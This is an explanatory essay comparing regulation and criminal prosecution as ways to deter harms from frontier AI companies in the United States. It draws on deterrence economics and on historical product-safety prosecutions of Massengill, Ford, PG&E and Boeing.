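# Regulation and Prosecution as Ways to Govern Harms from Frontier AI in the United States

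## How prosecution and regulation each deter harm

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on frontier AI, and in 2026 prosecutors and state attorneys general began applying general criminal and consumer law to these companies. If a chatbot contributes to deaths, or an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to act over many steps with limited human direction) breaks into computers, can punishing the company replace rules that bind it beforehand?

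Regulation here means duties that a statute or an agency sets before harm occurs, and an authority that checks compliance. Prosecution means a criminal case that a government brings over an offense already committed. Civil enforcement falls between the two. It is a government lawsuit for money penalties or court orders that ends without a criminal conviction. Lawyers call prevention "ex ante" and response "ex post". *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the choice between ex ante and ex post first among seven factors that should guide the design of AI laws.

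### Who can act, and what each can order

No single authority in the United States governs AI companies. Congress can set duties, define federal crimes, create agencies and override state law (preemption), but it does not bring cases. Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gave them. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, can investigate a company and sue it over unfair or deceptive practices. It cannot bring criminal charges, so it refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors can charge only offenses Congress has already defined.

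The states hold the remaining authority, which is substantial. Homicide is mostly a matter of state law, and so is much of consumer protection. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can bring civil suits and, in some states, criminal cases. In other states, local prosecutors handle nearly all crime. Private plaintiffs, such as an injured user or a dead user's family, can sue for damages.

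| Who | Before harm occurs | After harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Sets duties, defines federal crimes, creates and funds agencies, displaces state law | Holds hearings and changes the law for the future |
| Federal agencies | Write rules and inspect, where a statute gives them the power | Seek civil penalties and corrective orders, and in some industries recalls |
| Justice Department | Very little | Brings criminal charges that can end in fines, probation, restitution or prison for individuals; brings civil suits for the government |
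| State legislatures | Set duties and define state crimes, unless federal law displaces them | Change the law for the future |
| State attorneys general | Demand documents and issue warnings | Sue for penalties, refunds and injunctions; in some states bring criminal charges |
| Private plaintiffs | Occasionally win an injunction against a threatened harm | Sue for damages |

A federal prosecutor cannot order a developer to test a model before release or to hold back the release. Prosecutors gain that sort of influence only over a company already in legal trouble, through a settlement or the conditions a judge attaches to a sentence.

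### What makes a company guilty

A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so reasonable doubt about any one of them requires acquittal. A civil plaintiff usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

A crime requires an act, and a failure to act counts only where the law already imposed a duty. A developer that left out a safeguard has therefore committed no crime of omission unless a statute, rule or special relationship required one. Prosecutors can try to treat the release of the product as the act instead, but then they have to show what was criminal about releasing it.

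Prosecutors must also prove mens rea, the state of mind that the offense requires. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute issued in 1962 and many states have copied in part, ranks four such states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, is the most likely to matter for a product. An engineer who read a test report about the danger and shipped the product anyway may fit that definition, but one who never thought of the danger does not, however careless the oversight.

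When an offense includes a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. This requires showing that the result would not have happened without the conduct and that the link between them is close enough to justify blame. The Supreme Court read the first requirement strictly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A heroin dealer's customer had died with several drugs in his body, and the Court held that a drug that merely contributed to the death could not trigger the longer federal sentence for a death that "results" from the sale. The ruling interpreted one drug statute, and state homicide law varies, but it bears on any charge based on the theory that a chatbot contributed to a death. The second requirement is harder to meet when a person's free choice came between the product and the death, because courts often treat another person's deliberate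 act as breaking the chain of causation. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raises this problem.

Federal courts hold companies responsible for crimes committed by their employees and agents under a rule known as respondeat superior. The prosecutor must show that an employee or agent committed the offense within the scope of the job and meant at least in part to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted the rule for crimes in 1909, when it upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its traffic managers had granted to a sugar shipper. The board need not have approved the conduct, and in most federal courts even a written company policy against it is no defense. Many states require more of prosecutors for serious crimes. They follow the Model Penal Code, under which the prosecutor must show that the board or a senior manager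 authorized or recklessly tolerated the offense. This difference matters because homicide charges would usually come from a state.

Respondeat superior transfers guilt from a person to a company, so someone must be guilty first. In a large developer, one team may hold the test results, another the user complaints, and a third the decision to release, and perhaps nobody among them had the guilty state of mind. A federal appeals court let jurors add up what different employees knew in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, but other courts have been reluctant to establish intent this way. The rule also assumes a human wrongdoer, which makes it hard to apply when an AI agent carried out the intrusion, as in the cases that began in July 2026. Under a separate rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer can be convicted of certain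 public-welfare offenses that the officer had the power to prevent, even if the officer took no part in them.

A company cannot go to prison, so its main punishment is a fine. Section 3571 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011) caps an organization's fine at $500,000 for any felony and for a misdemeanor that results in death. The Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* lists the same default for every class of felony. In large corporate cases, the cap that matters is the alternative one in subsection (d), which is twice the offender's gross gain or twice the victims' gross loss, whichever is greater, unless calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing. The Department of Justice (2024) restates the provision in its manual for tax prosecutors. Only monetary gain and loss count, so the loss includes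 medical bills but not the value of a life as such.

Judges can also order restitution, which repays victims for their losses, and probation, which can last up to five years for a company convicted of a felony. Probation may require a compliance program or an outside monitor. These conditions are the closest a criminal court comes to regulating, but they bind only the convicted company and apply only after the offense.

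### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists treat all these sanctions as prices. The modern analysis starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. It assumes that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. The state's task is then to make the offender lose as much from the offense as everyone else does. Becker showed that if convicting offenders were certain and free, the right fine would equal the marginal harm, which is the harm that one more offense does. If convicting them costs money, the fine should cover that cost too.

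Real enforcement misses many offenders, and the penalty for those it reaches has to make up for the misses. Write p for the probability of punishment, F for the penalty and H for the harm. The deterrence condition, which people usually attach to Becker's name, is

p × F ≥ H, or equivalently F ≥ H ÷ p.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and illustrate it with a harm of $1,000 and a 25 percent chance of detection. The right fine is $4,000, because a 25 percent chance of paying it gives an expected fine of $1,000, equal to the harm. Someone facing that fine will commit the act only if their gain exceeds the harm to others.

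Suppose an AI product does $2 billion of harm, and governments succeed in punishing harms of this kind one time in ten. The penalty would have to be $20 billion for the expected penalty to equal the harm. If the company can pay only $5 billion, its expected penalty is a tenth of that, or $0.5 billion. That is a quarter of the harm, so the company leaves the other three quarters out of its calculations.

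Federal law would not close the gap even for a company with unlimited money. The maximum fine for a $2 billion loss would be twice that loss, or $4 billion, far below the $20 billion needed to meet the condition. With a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the expected fine would be $0.4 billion. Full restitution would raise the total to $6 billion and the expected payment to $0.6 billion, still under a third of the harm. These figures apply only if the whole $2 billion is financial loss. If the harm consisted of deaths with little measurable financial loss or gain, the maximum fine could fall to $500,000 per felony, with an expected value of $50,000.

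The threat of prosecution can still deter harm despite this shortfall. Polinsky and Shavell note that where liability depends on fault, so that a careful company escapes it, the expected penalty has to exceed only the cost of the precaution. In their example, a party will spend $700 to avoid an expected fine of $1,000. In the AI case, an expected penalty of $500 million would lead the company to buy a $300 million safeguard that would have averted the harm. It would not lead the company to accept a $1 billion delay in releasing a profitable model, although the delay would save society twice what it costs. Prosecution is therefore weakest where precautions are expensive.

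The comparison holds even though most dangerous releases end without disaster. If a release has a 5 percent chance of causing the $2 billion harm, the expected harm is $100 million and the expected penalty is $25 million, still one quarter of the harm.

Governments can try to close the gap by raising the penalty or the probability of detection. Raising the penalty is cheaper, since Polinsky and Shavell show that a $10,000 fine at a 10 percent chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine at 25 percent, with less spending on enforcement. But raising the penalty adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the offender can pay. To deter the company with $5 billion, the government would have to raise the probability from 10 to 40 percent, or to 50 percent if the law capped the penalty at $4 billion. Incident reports, mandatory records and inspections raise that probability, and these are largely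 tools of regulation. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects the number of offenses more than the severity of punishment does, though he found no prominent theory that explained why.

Becker assumes that offenders pay their own fines, an assumption that fits companies badly. Shareholders pay a company's fine, perhaps years later, and the managers who approved the release may have left by then.

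### Shavell's four factors

The arithmetic shows how large a penalty must be, but not when a society should rely on penalties. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, is the standard treatment of that choice. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared safety regulation with tort, the branch of civil law under which injured people sue for damages. His answer depends on differences in knowledge between companies and the government, whether companies can pay for the harm they do, the chance that they will escape suit, and administrative costs. He wrote decades before frontier AI existed, so how these factors apply to it is debatable.

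The first consideration is who understands the risks better. A company that knows more than officials do can weigh each precaution against its cost, while a poorly informed regulator may demand the wrong precaution or miss the right one. This favors liability, and frontier developers seem to fit the description because they have the models, the internal test results and the records of use. But developers are often surprised too. Curl and Rozenshtein describe AI progress as rapid and uneven, and give the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which was suddenly much better at mathematics, a field where critics had found earlier models weak. And on some dangers, such as weapons programs or the methods of foreign hackers, the government may know more than any company. The argument depends mainly on whether officials' ignorance is permanent. If a reporting or testing law could inform them, their present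 ignorance is a poor reason to have no such law, though it is still a fair reason for them to be modest about prescribing how a model should work.

Ability to pay favors regulation once the possible harm is large enough, because a company can't lose more than it has. The dispute is about which harms to plan for. Any major developer can compensate one family, and some developers belong to companies that could absorb a loss of many billions of dollars. The Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it weighs safety rules. At that value, the $2 billion in the example above equals about 150 deaths, and a very rich company could afford it. Ten thousand deaths would come to $130 billion, which would ruin most companies. Small developers would reach their limit much sooner. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a National Academies chapter, also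 gives companies' inability to pay for the injuries they cause as a reason for regulation.

Of these factors, a company's chance of escaping suit varies the most from one AI harm to another. A chatbot company typically has a record of the conversation on its own servers, so a grieving family that obtains it can show exactly what the product wrote. That is better evidence than many victims of pollution ever get. Other harms are harder to trace. If a criminal downloads a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work) and runs it at home, the developer has no log, and victims may never learn that AI was involved. Curl and Rozenshtein raise a related concern, that measures which decentralize the AI industry may make enforcement harder. This factor strongly favors regulation for untraceable harms, but hardly favors it for harm to a known user of a hosted chatbot.

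Administrative costs favor liability over regulation. A court examines a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check every company, including the many that will never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) modeled this difference and concluded that negligence law, which penalizes careless conduct only when it leads to harm, has an inherent cost advantage over regulation. The National Academies chapter adds that tort law suits very improbable events, since writing and enforcing rules against them takes much time and money. But only a few companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could examine all of them for a small fraction of what the government spends on inspecting workplaces or food. The argument about improbable events is also weaker when one event could be catastrophic, because the harm from the first case could outweigh the money saved by waiting for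 it.

Two factors favor liability and two favor regulation, but counting them isn't enough to choose between the tools because each factor's importance varies greatly from harm to harm. Shavell concluded that liability should mainly govern activities that create the risk of a typical tort, while the law should directly constrain significant hazards to health or the environment. A chatbot that gives one person bad advice resembles the typical tort, while a model that could help someone attack a power grid is closer to the environmental hazard. A single rule for "AI harm" would therefore suit one of them poorly. Combining the tools is usually better than choosing between them, as Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In his model, the regulator errs because it lacks knowledge, and liability is too weak because some companies escape suit or cannot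 pay in full, so either tool may be superior to the other.

### When the sanction is criminal

Shavell's comparison concerned civil liability, and prosecution differs from it in ways that cut in both directions.

Prosecutors can act even when no victim has the money or patience to sue. They can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants, which should make it harder for a company to hide what it did. But they must meet a higher standard of proof than civil plaintiffs, and they choose which cases to bring under pressure from other crimes, limited budgets and politics. As a hypothetical example, if civil suits over the $2 billion harm succeeded three times in ten and prosecutions one time in ten, a civil award of about $6.7 billion would deter as well as a criminal penalty of $20 billion.

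The requirement of a guilty mind also complicates the first of Shavell's factors. If guilt depends on consciously disregarding a risk, a company has some reason not to find out about the risk, because a prosecutor can later read the record of any alarming test to a jury. Courts limit this incentive by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but only if the defendant already believed that the fact was highly probable. A duty to run the test removes the company's choice not to find out. This seems a stronger argument for regulation than the usual complaint that prosecution comes too late, because the threat of prosecution could itself reduce what anyone knows about a model.

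Civil law cannot punish with prison. *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell 1985) gives the economic case for prison, which is that the fine needed to deter sometimes exceeds everything the offender owns. Polinsky and Shavell reason that the state should use fines up to the limit before it turns to prison, because prison consumes money while a fine only transfers it. On this logic, the case for threatening executives personally is strongest for harms larger than the company's assets, where fining the company deters least. An executive's own wealth might cover only a tiny part of the damage, but anybody would place a high value on years of freedom. The prosecutor still has to prove that the particular executive is guilty, which may be harder in a big organization than convicting the company.

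Finally, legislatures can criminalize conduct even when it harms no one, such as lying to an inspector, destroying an incident record or releasing a product without a required test. These offenses are easier to prove because the prosecutor does not have to show that the defendant caused a death, and there is much less room to dispute whether a report was false or a test took place. Conviction is therefore more likely, which strengthens deterrence when penalties cannot be raised further. But prosecutors can bring these cases only after a legislature or an agency has written the duty into law.

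## What drugs, cars, power lines and aircraft show, 1906 to 2025

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 gave federal prosecutors a narrow law to enforce. It made shipping adulterated or misbranded medicine across state lines a misdemeanor, but did not require anyone to find out whether a medicine was poisonous before selling it. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the first bill to replace the 1906 Act, describes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of those years in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* as largely a policing body that acted after the fact. If a drug matched its stated strength and carried an accurate label, the agency could not stop its sale, however lethal it was. Cavers was not a neutral observer, but the events of 1937 supported his account.

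### Drugs

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The company sent out 633 shipments. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. A few animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported it.

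Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it.

Prosecutors' legal options were also limited. Samuel Massengill, the owner, pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding. *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, a notice from the National Library of Medicine, records a fine of $16,800 after the judge dismissed some counts. A second notice from the library records another plea and a fine of $9,300. The total of $26,100 comes to about $250 per death, or a little under $6,000 in today's money. Civil suits cost the company much more. *Time* reported in October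 1938 that victims' relatives had already collected over $150,000.

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if an earlier version had passed, because those versions let the FDA seize a dangerous drug but did not require the seller to show that it was safe. After the deaths, Congress added a section requiring the manufacturer of a new drug to file its safety tests, the drug's composition and its production methods. The manufacturer could start selling after 60 days unless the government refused the application or took up to 180 days to study it. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, adds that the 1938 Act formally authorized factory inspections and allowed the agency to seek injunctions.

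The best-known test of that section came in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, repeatedly found the safety evidence incomplete, and each finding restarted the 60-day review period. The application was still pending in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of affected children were born in Europe, and about 17 in the United States, where the applicant had given samples to doctors under the law's exemption for experimental use. West German prosecutors put executives of the manufacturer on trial in 1968, but the trial ended without a verdict in 1970, after the manufacturer had agreed to compensate the victims. The better outcome in the United States was partly due to Kelsey's persistence, which no statute guarantees, but she needed the statute's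 authority to delay the drug.

Premarket testing is less useful when the required tests predict harm poorly. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) argues that Congress adopted animal testing in haste after the Elixir deaths, that animal tests predict human reactions poorly, and that the rule tied drug development to a weak method for decades.

### Company officers under the 1938 Act

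The 1938 Act kept criminal penalties, and prosecutors soon used them against individuals. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The products in his case included digitalis tablets, a heart medicine, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets*. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts, although the government had no proof that he knew anything was wrong with the drugs.

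The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the Act was a type of law in which "penalties serve as effective means of regulation". Prosecutors did not have to meet the usual requirement of proving that the defendant was aware of wrongdoing, and anyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment could be convicted. Frankfurter conceded that this could be harsh but thought Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least inform themselves rather than on a helpless public. He declined to say which employees the rule covered and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

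Justice Frank Murphy objected that guilt is personal and that only Congress can define a crime. He pointed out that the Senate's version of the 1906 Act had expressly made officers liable, and that Congress had dropped the clause before enacting the law. His objection still matters for proposals that courts extend the rule to a new industry without new legislation.

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to John Park, president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about insanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. FDA inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse during a 12-day inspection in late 1971 and again in March 1972, though conditions had improved by then. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. The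 jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this verdict too. It held that officers with authority over a problem must look for violations and correct them, and above all must put measures in place to prevent them. An officer may argue that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. Once he offers evidence of that, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it.

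Under general criminal law, a company president would not ordinarily be convicted because of rats in a warehouse in another city. But Congress had made it an offense to hold food under those conditions, and the Court based Park's duty on that statute and his position in the company. The evidence also came from the FDA. Its inspectors found the rodents, and its 1970 letter undercut Park's claim that he could safely rely on the people who ran sanitation, since most of them were responsible for both warehouses. Prosecutors can therefore use the responsible corporate officer doctrine to enforce a regulatory statute, but the doctrine cannot replace the statute.

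Park's fines totaled only $250, but later sentences have been heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, the father and son who ran an Iowa egg company that caused a large salmonella outbreak.

### Cars

Unlike Park's prosecutors, Indiana's prosecutors used general homicide law against Ford and could not point to a safety rule that the company had broken. On August 10, 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind near Goshen. The fuel tank ruptured, and three teenage girls died in the fire. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide.

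Indiana's revised homicide statute had taken effect only on July 1, so the state could not rest its case on the original design, according to Cullen, Maakestad and Cavender's 1987 history of the case, *Corporate Crime Under Attack*. It had to show that Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or fix the car in the 41 days before the crash. In June, under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Ford had announced a recall of about 1.5 million cars, and it could argue that it was already acting. The judge also excluded many of the internal documents that the prosecutor wanted to show the jury, because they concerned other model years.

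Ford's lawyers pointed out that the 1973 Pinto met every federal standard in force when the company built it. NHTSA had proposed a rear-impact test for fuel systems in 1969, but the test first applied to 1977 models. The lawyers also argued that the van had hit the Pinto so fast that any small car would have burned. The jury deliberated for four days and acquitted Ford on March 13, 1980. A conviction on all three counts would have cost the company at most $30,000. Two years earlier, a California civil jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages over another Pinto fire, though the judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

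Ford's acquittal is only one case and does not prove that a manufacturer cannot be convicted of homicide. The county prosecutor had a very small budget and relied on volunteers, and a better-funded office with a statute that had been in force longer might have won. But compliance with federal standards helped Ford's defense, so a weak or late rule can hinder a prosecution more than its drafters intended.

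### Gas pipes and power lines

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, faced criminal charges under both kinds of law within a decade. On September 9, 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Detailed federal rules already specified what records pipeline operators had to keep and how they had to assess old pipes. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E on five counts of knowingly and willfully violating those rules and one count of obstructing the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The jury acquitted the company on six other counts.

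The fine was $3 million, the ordinary maximum of $500,000 for each of six felonies. Prosecutors had sought up to $562 million under an alternative rule that allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gain, but they dropped the request while the jury was deliberating. State regulators had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty in 2015, more than 500 times the criminal fine. Congress had passed a law in 2011 that raised civil penalties for pipeline violations and required operators to verify their pressure records.

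The judge also put PG&E on probation for five years with an outside monitor. On November 8, 2018, in the second year of that probation, a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower, dropping a live line. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. It paid the maximum fine, about $3.5 million, plus $500,000 for the cost of the investigation.

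The county prosecutor convicted a huge company of homicide without a special statute, which was a success for general criminal law. But PG&E had unusual reasons to plead guilty. It was in bankruptcy, and a 2019 state law required it to resolve the bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, to gain access to a new fund for future wildfire claims. California had also begun to require each utility to submit a yearly fire-prevention plan, and the 2019 law tied some of the fund's protections to a state safety certificate.

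William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation, tried to use it as a regulator would. He questioned the company about its lines and added conditions on tree trimming and inspections. When the probation expired in January 2022, he reported that it had failed to rehabilitate PG&E, and he counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during its five years. Conviction and court supervision together did not make the company safe. The conviction may still have had some effect, because drought and decades of neglected equipment would have made fires likely under any supervisor.

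### Aircraft

Boeing fitted its 737 MAX airliner with MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the software.

Federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not with homicide. Two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training pilots would need. The offense was deceiving a regulator, so prosecutors could not have brought this charge without an FAA to certify aircraft and set training.

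Prosecutors filed the charge in January 2021 together with a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge on conditions, usually a payment, an admission of facts and a compliance program. Prosecutors drop the charge if the company meets the conditions, and can use its admissions at trial if it does not. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The airlines that had bought the plane received $1.77 billion, and $500 million went to a fund for the families.

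Congress had already changed the rules through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, eleven days before the agreement. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It also gives the agency more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and requires the agency to revisit its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to a failure. The Act could apply to every manufacturer and future design, whereas the agreement bound Boeing alone for three years.

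Two days before the agreement's three years ended, in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* sets out what followed. In May 2024 the Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms in December. In May 2025 the Department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and in November the judge granted its request to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the families' lawyer accused the Department of backtracking.

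O'Connor largely agreed with the families. In the order, which FlightGlobal quotes, he wrote that the agreement with Boeing did not secure the accountability needed for the safety of the flying public. He called the government's concern about the risks of a trial "unserious", according to The Texas Lawbook, because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He dismissed the case anyway because he believed precedent left him no ground to refuse. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, then held that the victims' rights law gave it no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The challenges ended in June 2026.

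No individual went to prison either. Prosecutors tried one of the two employees, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### What the companies paid

Dividing each criminal penalty by the number of deaths gives a rough measure of how closely the punishment followed the harm.

| Case | Deaths | Charge | Result | Criminal penalty | Per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
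| Massengill, 1938 | 105 | Adulteration and misbranding | Guilty pleas | $26,100 | About $250 |
| Ford, 1980 | 3 | Reckless homicide | Acquittal | None (maximum $30,000) | None |
| PG&E, San Bruno, 2017 | 8 | Pipeline-safety violations and obstruction | Jury conviction | $3 million | $375,000 |
| PG&E, Camp Fire, 2020 | 84 charged | Involuntary manslaughter and causing a fire | Guilty plea | About $3.5 million | About $42,000 |
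| Boeing, 2021 and 2025 | 346 | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Dismissal after two agreements | $487.2 million | About $1.4 million |

These amounts are all far below the $13 million that the Department of Transportation assigns to preventing one death. They also do not rise with the seriousness of the charge, since PG&E paid much less per death for manslaughter than for breaking pipeline rules. Boeing's penalty is the largest because prosecutors could measure a financial gain. They estimated that the company had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training for pilots. Doubling that gain gives $487.2 million, a figure that would have been the same if nobody had died.

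Civil law produced much larger payments. PG&E set aside $13.5 billion for people harmed by several years of wildfires. The two funds for the Boeing families hold $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. That is about $2.7 million per death, though the money came from the agreements with prosecutors. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million over the death of one passenger, Samya Stumo, according to Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter's Death in Boeing Crash*. If the threat of paying deterred these companies at all, most of that threat came from outside the criminal courts.

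### Evidence on what deters companies

Case histories cannot show how many harms the threat of punishment prevented. Sally Simpson, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues looked for a deterrent effect in a systematic review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), and an article, *What Works?* (2016). They converted the results of published and unpublished studies of companies and managers to a common scale and pooled them by type of intervention. Punitive sanctions alone showed no consistent deterrent effect. The clearest effects came from combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and advice on compliance.

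This is weak evidence that punishment fails. It more strongly supports the conclusion that nobody has shown punishment to work on its own. The underlying studies vary widely in quality. Some compare companies before and after a sanction, and others ask managers or students what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Large companies are also convicted so rarely that little can be learned from statistical analysis of those cases, and studies could easily miss a small effect.

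The evidence on inspections is stronger because California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its targets at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, *Science*, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and injury costs by 26 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival.

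Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were improving anyway. But inspectors could also fine employers, so the study cannot separate the effect of inspection from the effect of penalties. It covers common injuries at ordinary workplaces, where inspectors can recognize hazards such as a missing machine guard. Most of these injuries still occurred despite the inspections.

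Publicity can spread the effect of a penalty beyond the company that pays it. Matthew Johnson, one of the three researchers, later studied the federal workplace-safety agency's practice of issuing a press release when a fine passed a set threshold. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), he compared the areas around workplaces with fines just above and just below the threshold, and estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry about as much as 210 inspections. This supports an argument for prosecution that the fines in the table don't reflect, since a criminal charge attracts more attention than almost any inspection. But the agency could publicize those violations only because it had rules that defined them and inspectors who found them.

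### Regulators that failed and prosecutors who found evidence

Most of these disasters happened in industries that already had regulators. NHTSA took years to adopt a rear-impact standard while Pintos were on the road. The NTSB found that California's utility commission had failed to detect the weaknesses in PG&E's pipeline program before the San Bruno explosion. It also blamed state and federal exemptions that had let old pipes go without pressure tests.

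The FAA's record on the 737 MAX is worse, because the agency had warning of further crashes. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the legal power to ground the plane, but instead it told pilots how to respond to the malfunction and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came about three months after that analysis.

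Criminal investigators sometimes found evidence that the regulator had not. Early in 2019, Boeing gave the Justice Department internal messages in which Forkner said he had unknowingly misled regulators, but the FAA did not receive them until October. After the Camp Fire, the Butte County district attorney's investigators seized hardware from the power line and pieced together how PG&E had inspected it. Prosecutors do not depend on a working relationship with the company, and an agency that has approved a product may be reluctant to discover that it made a mistake.

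These failures are an argument for keeping prosecutors and civil plaintiffs even where a regulator exists, but a weaker argument for doing without a regulator. The investigators arrived after people had died, and in both the San Bruno and Boeing cases the charges depended on duties the companies owed to an agency that had performed badly.

### Limits of the analogy to AI

Historians remember these cases because they ended in disaster. No famous trial follows when an examiner rejects a drug or a plant manager fixes a valve for fear of prison, so a handful of disasters cannot show how often regulation or prosecution works. Disasters also tend to lead to new statutes, which makes regulation look like the lesson of each one.

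Regulators in the older industries could also draw on tests that gave reliable evidence of safety. Toxicologists could have identified diethylene glycol as a poison in 1937, and engineers knew how to pressure-test a pipe. Developers and governments test frontier models, but a model can behave differently with new instructions or new software tools, and nobody has shown that passing a given test is as good evidence of a model's safety as passing a pressure test is of a pipe's. A law that permanently required today's tests could repeat the mistake that critics see in the animal-testing rule. This is a stronger objection to detailed technical standards than to duties to test, keep records and report incidents, which a legislature can impose without settling on one testing method.

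Recalls would work differently too. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, much faster than 239 inspectors could collect bottles. But once a developer has published a model's weights, no inspector can collect the copies. Checks before release therefore matter more for models with published weights, while prompt incident reports may prevent much of the harm from models that run only on the company's servers.

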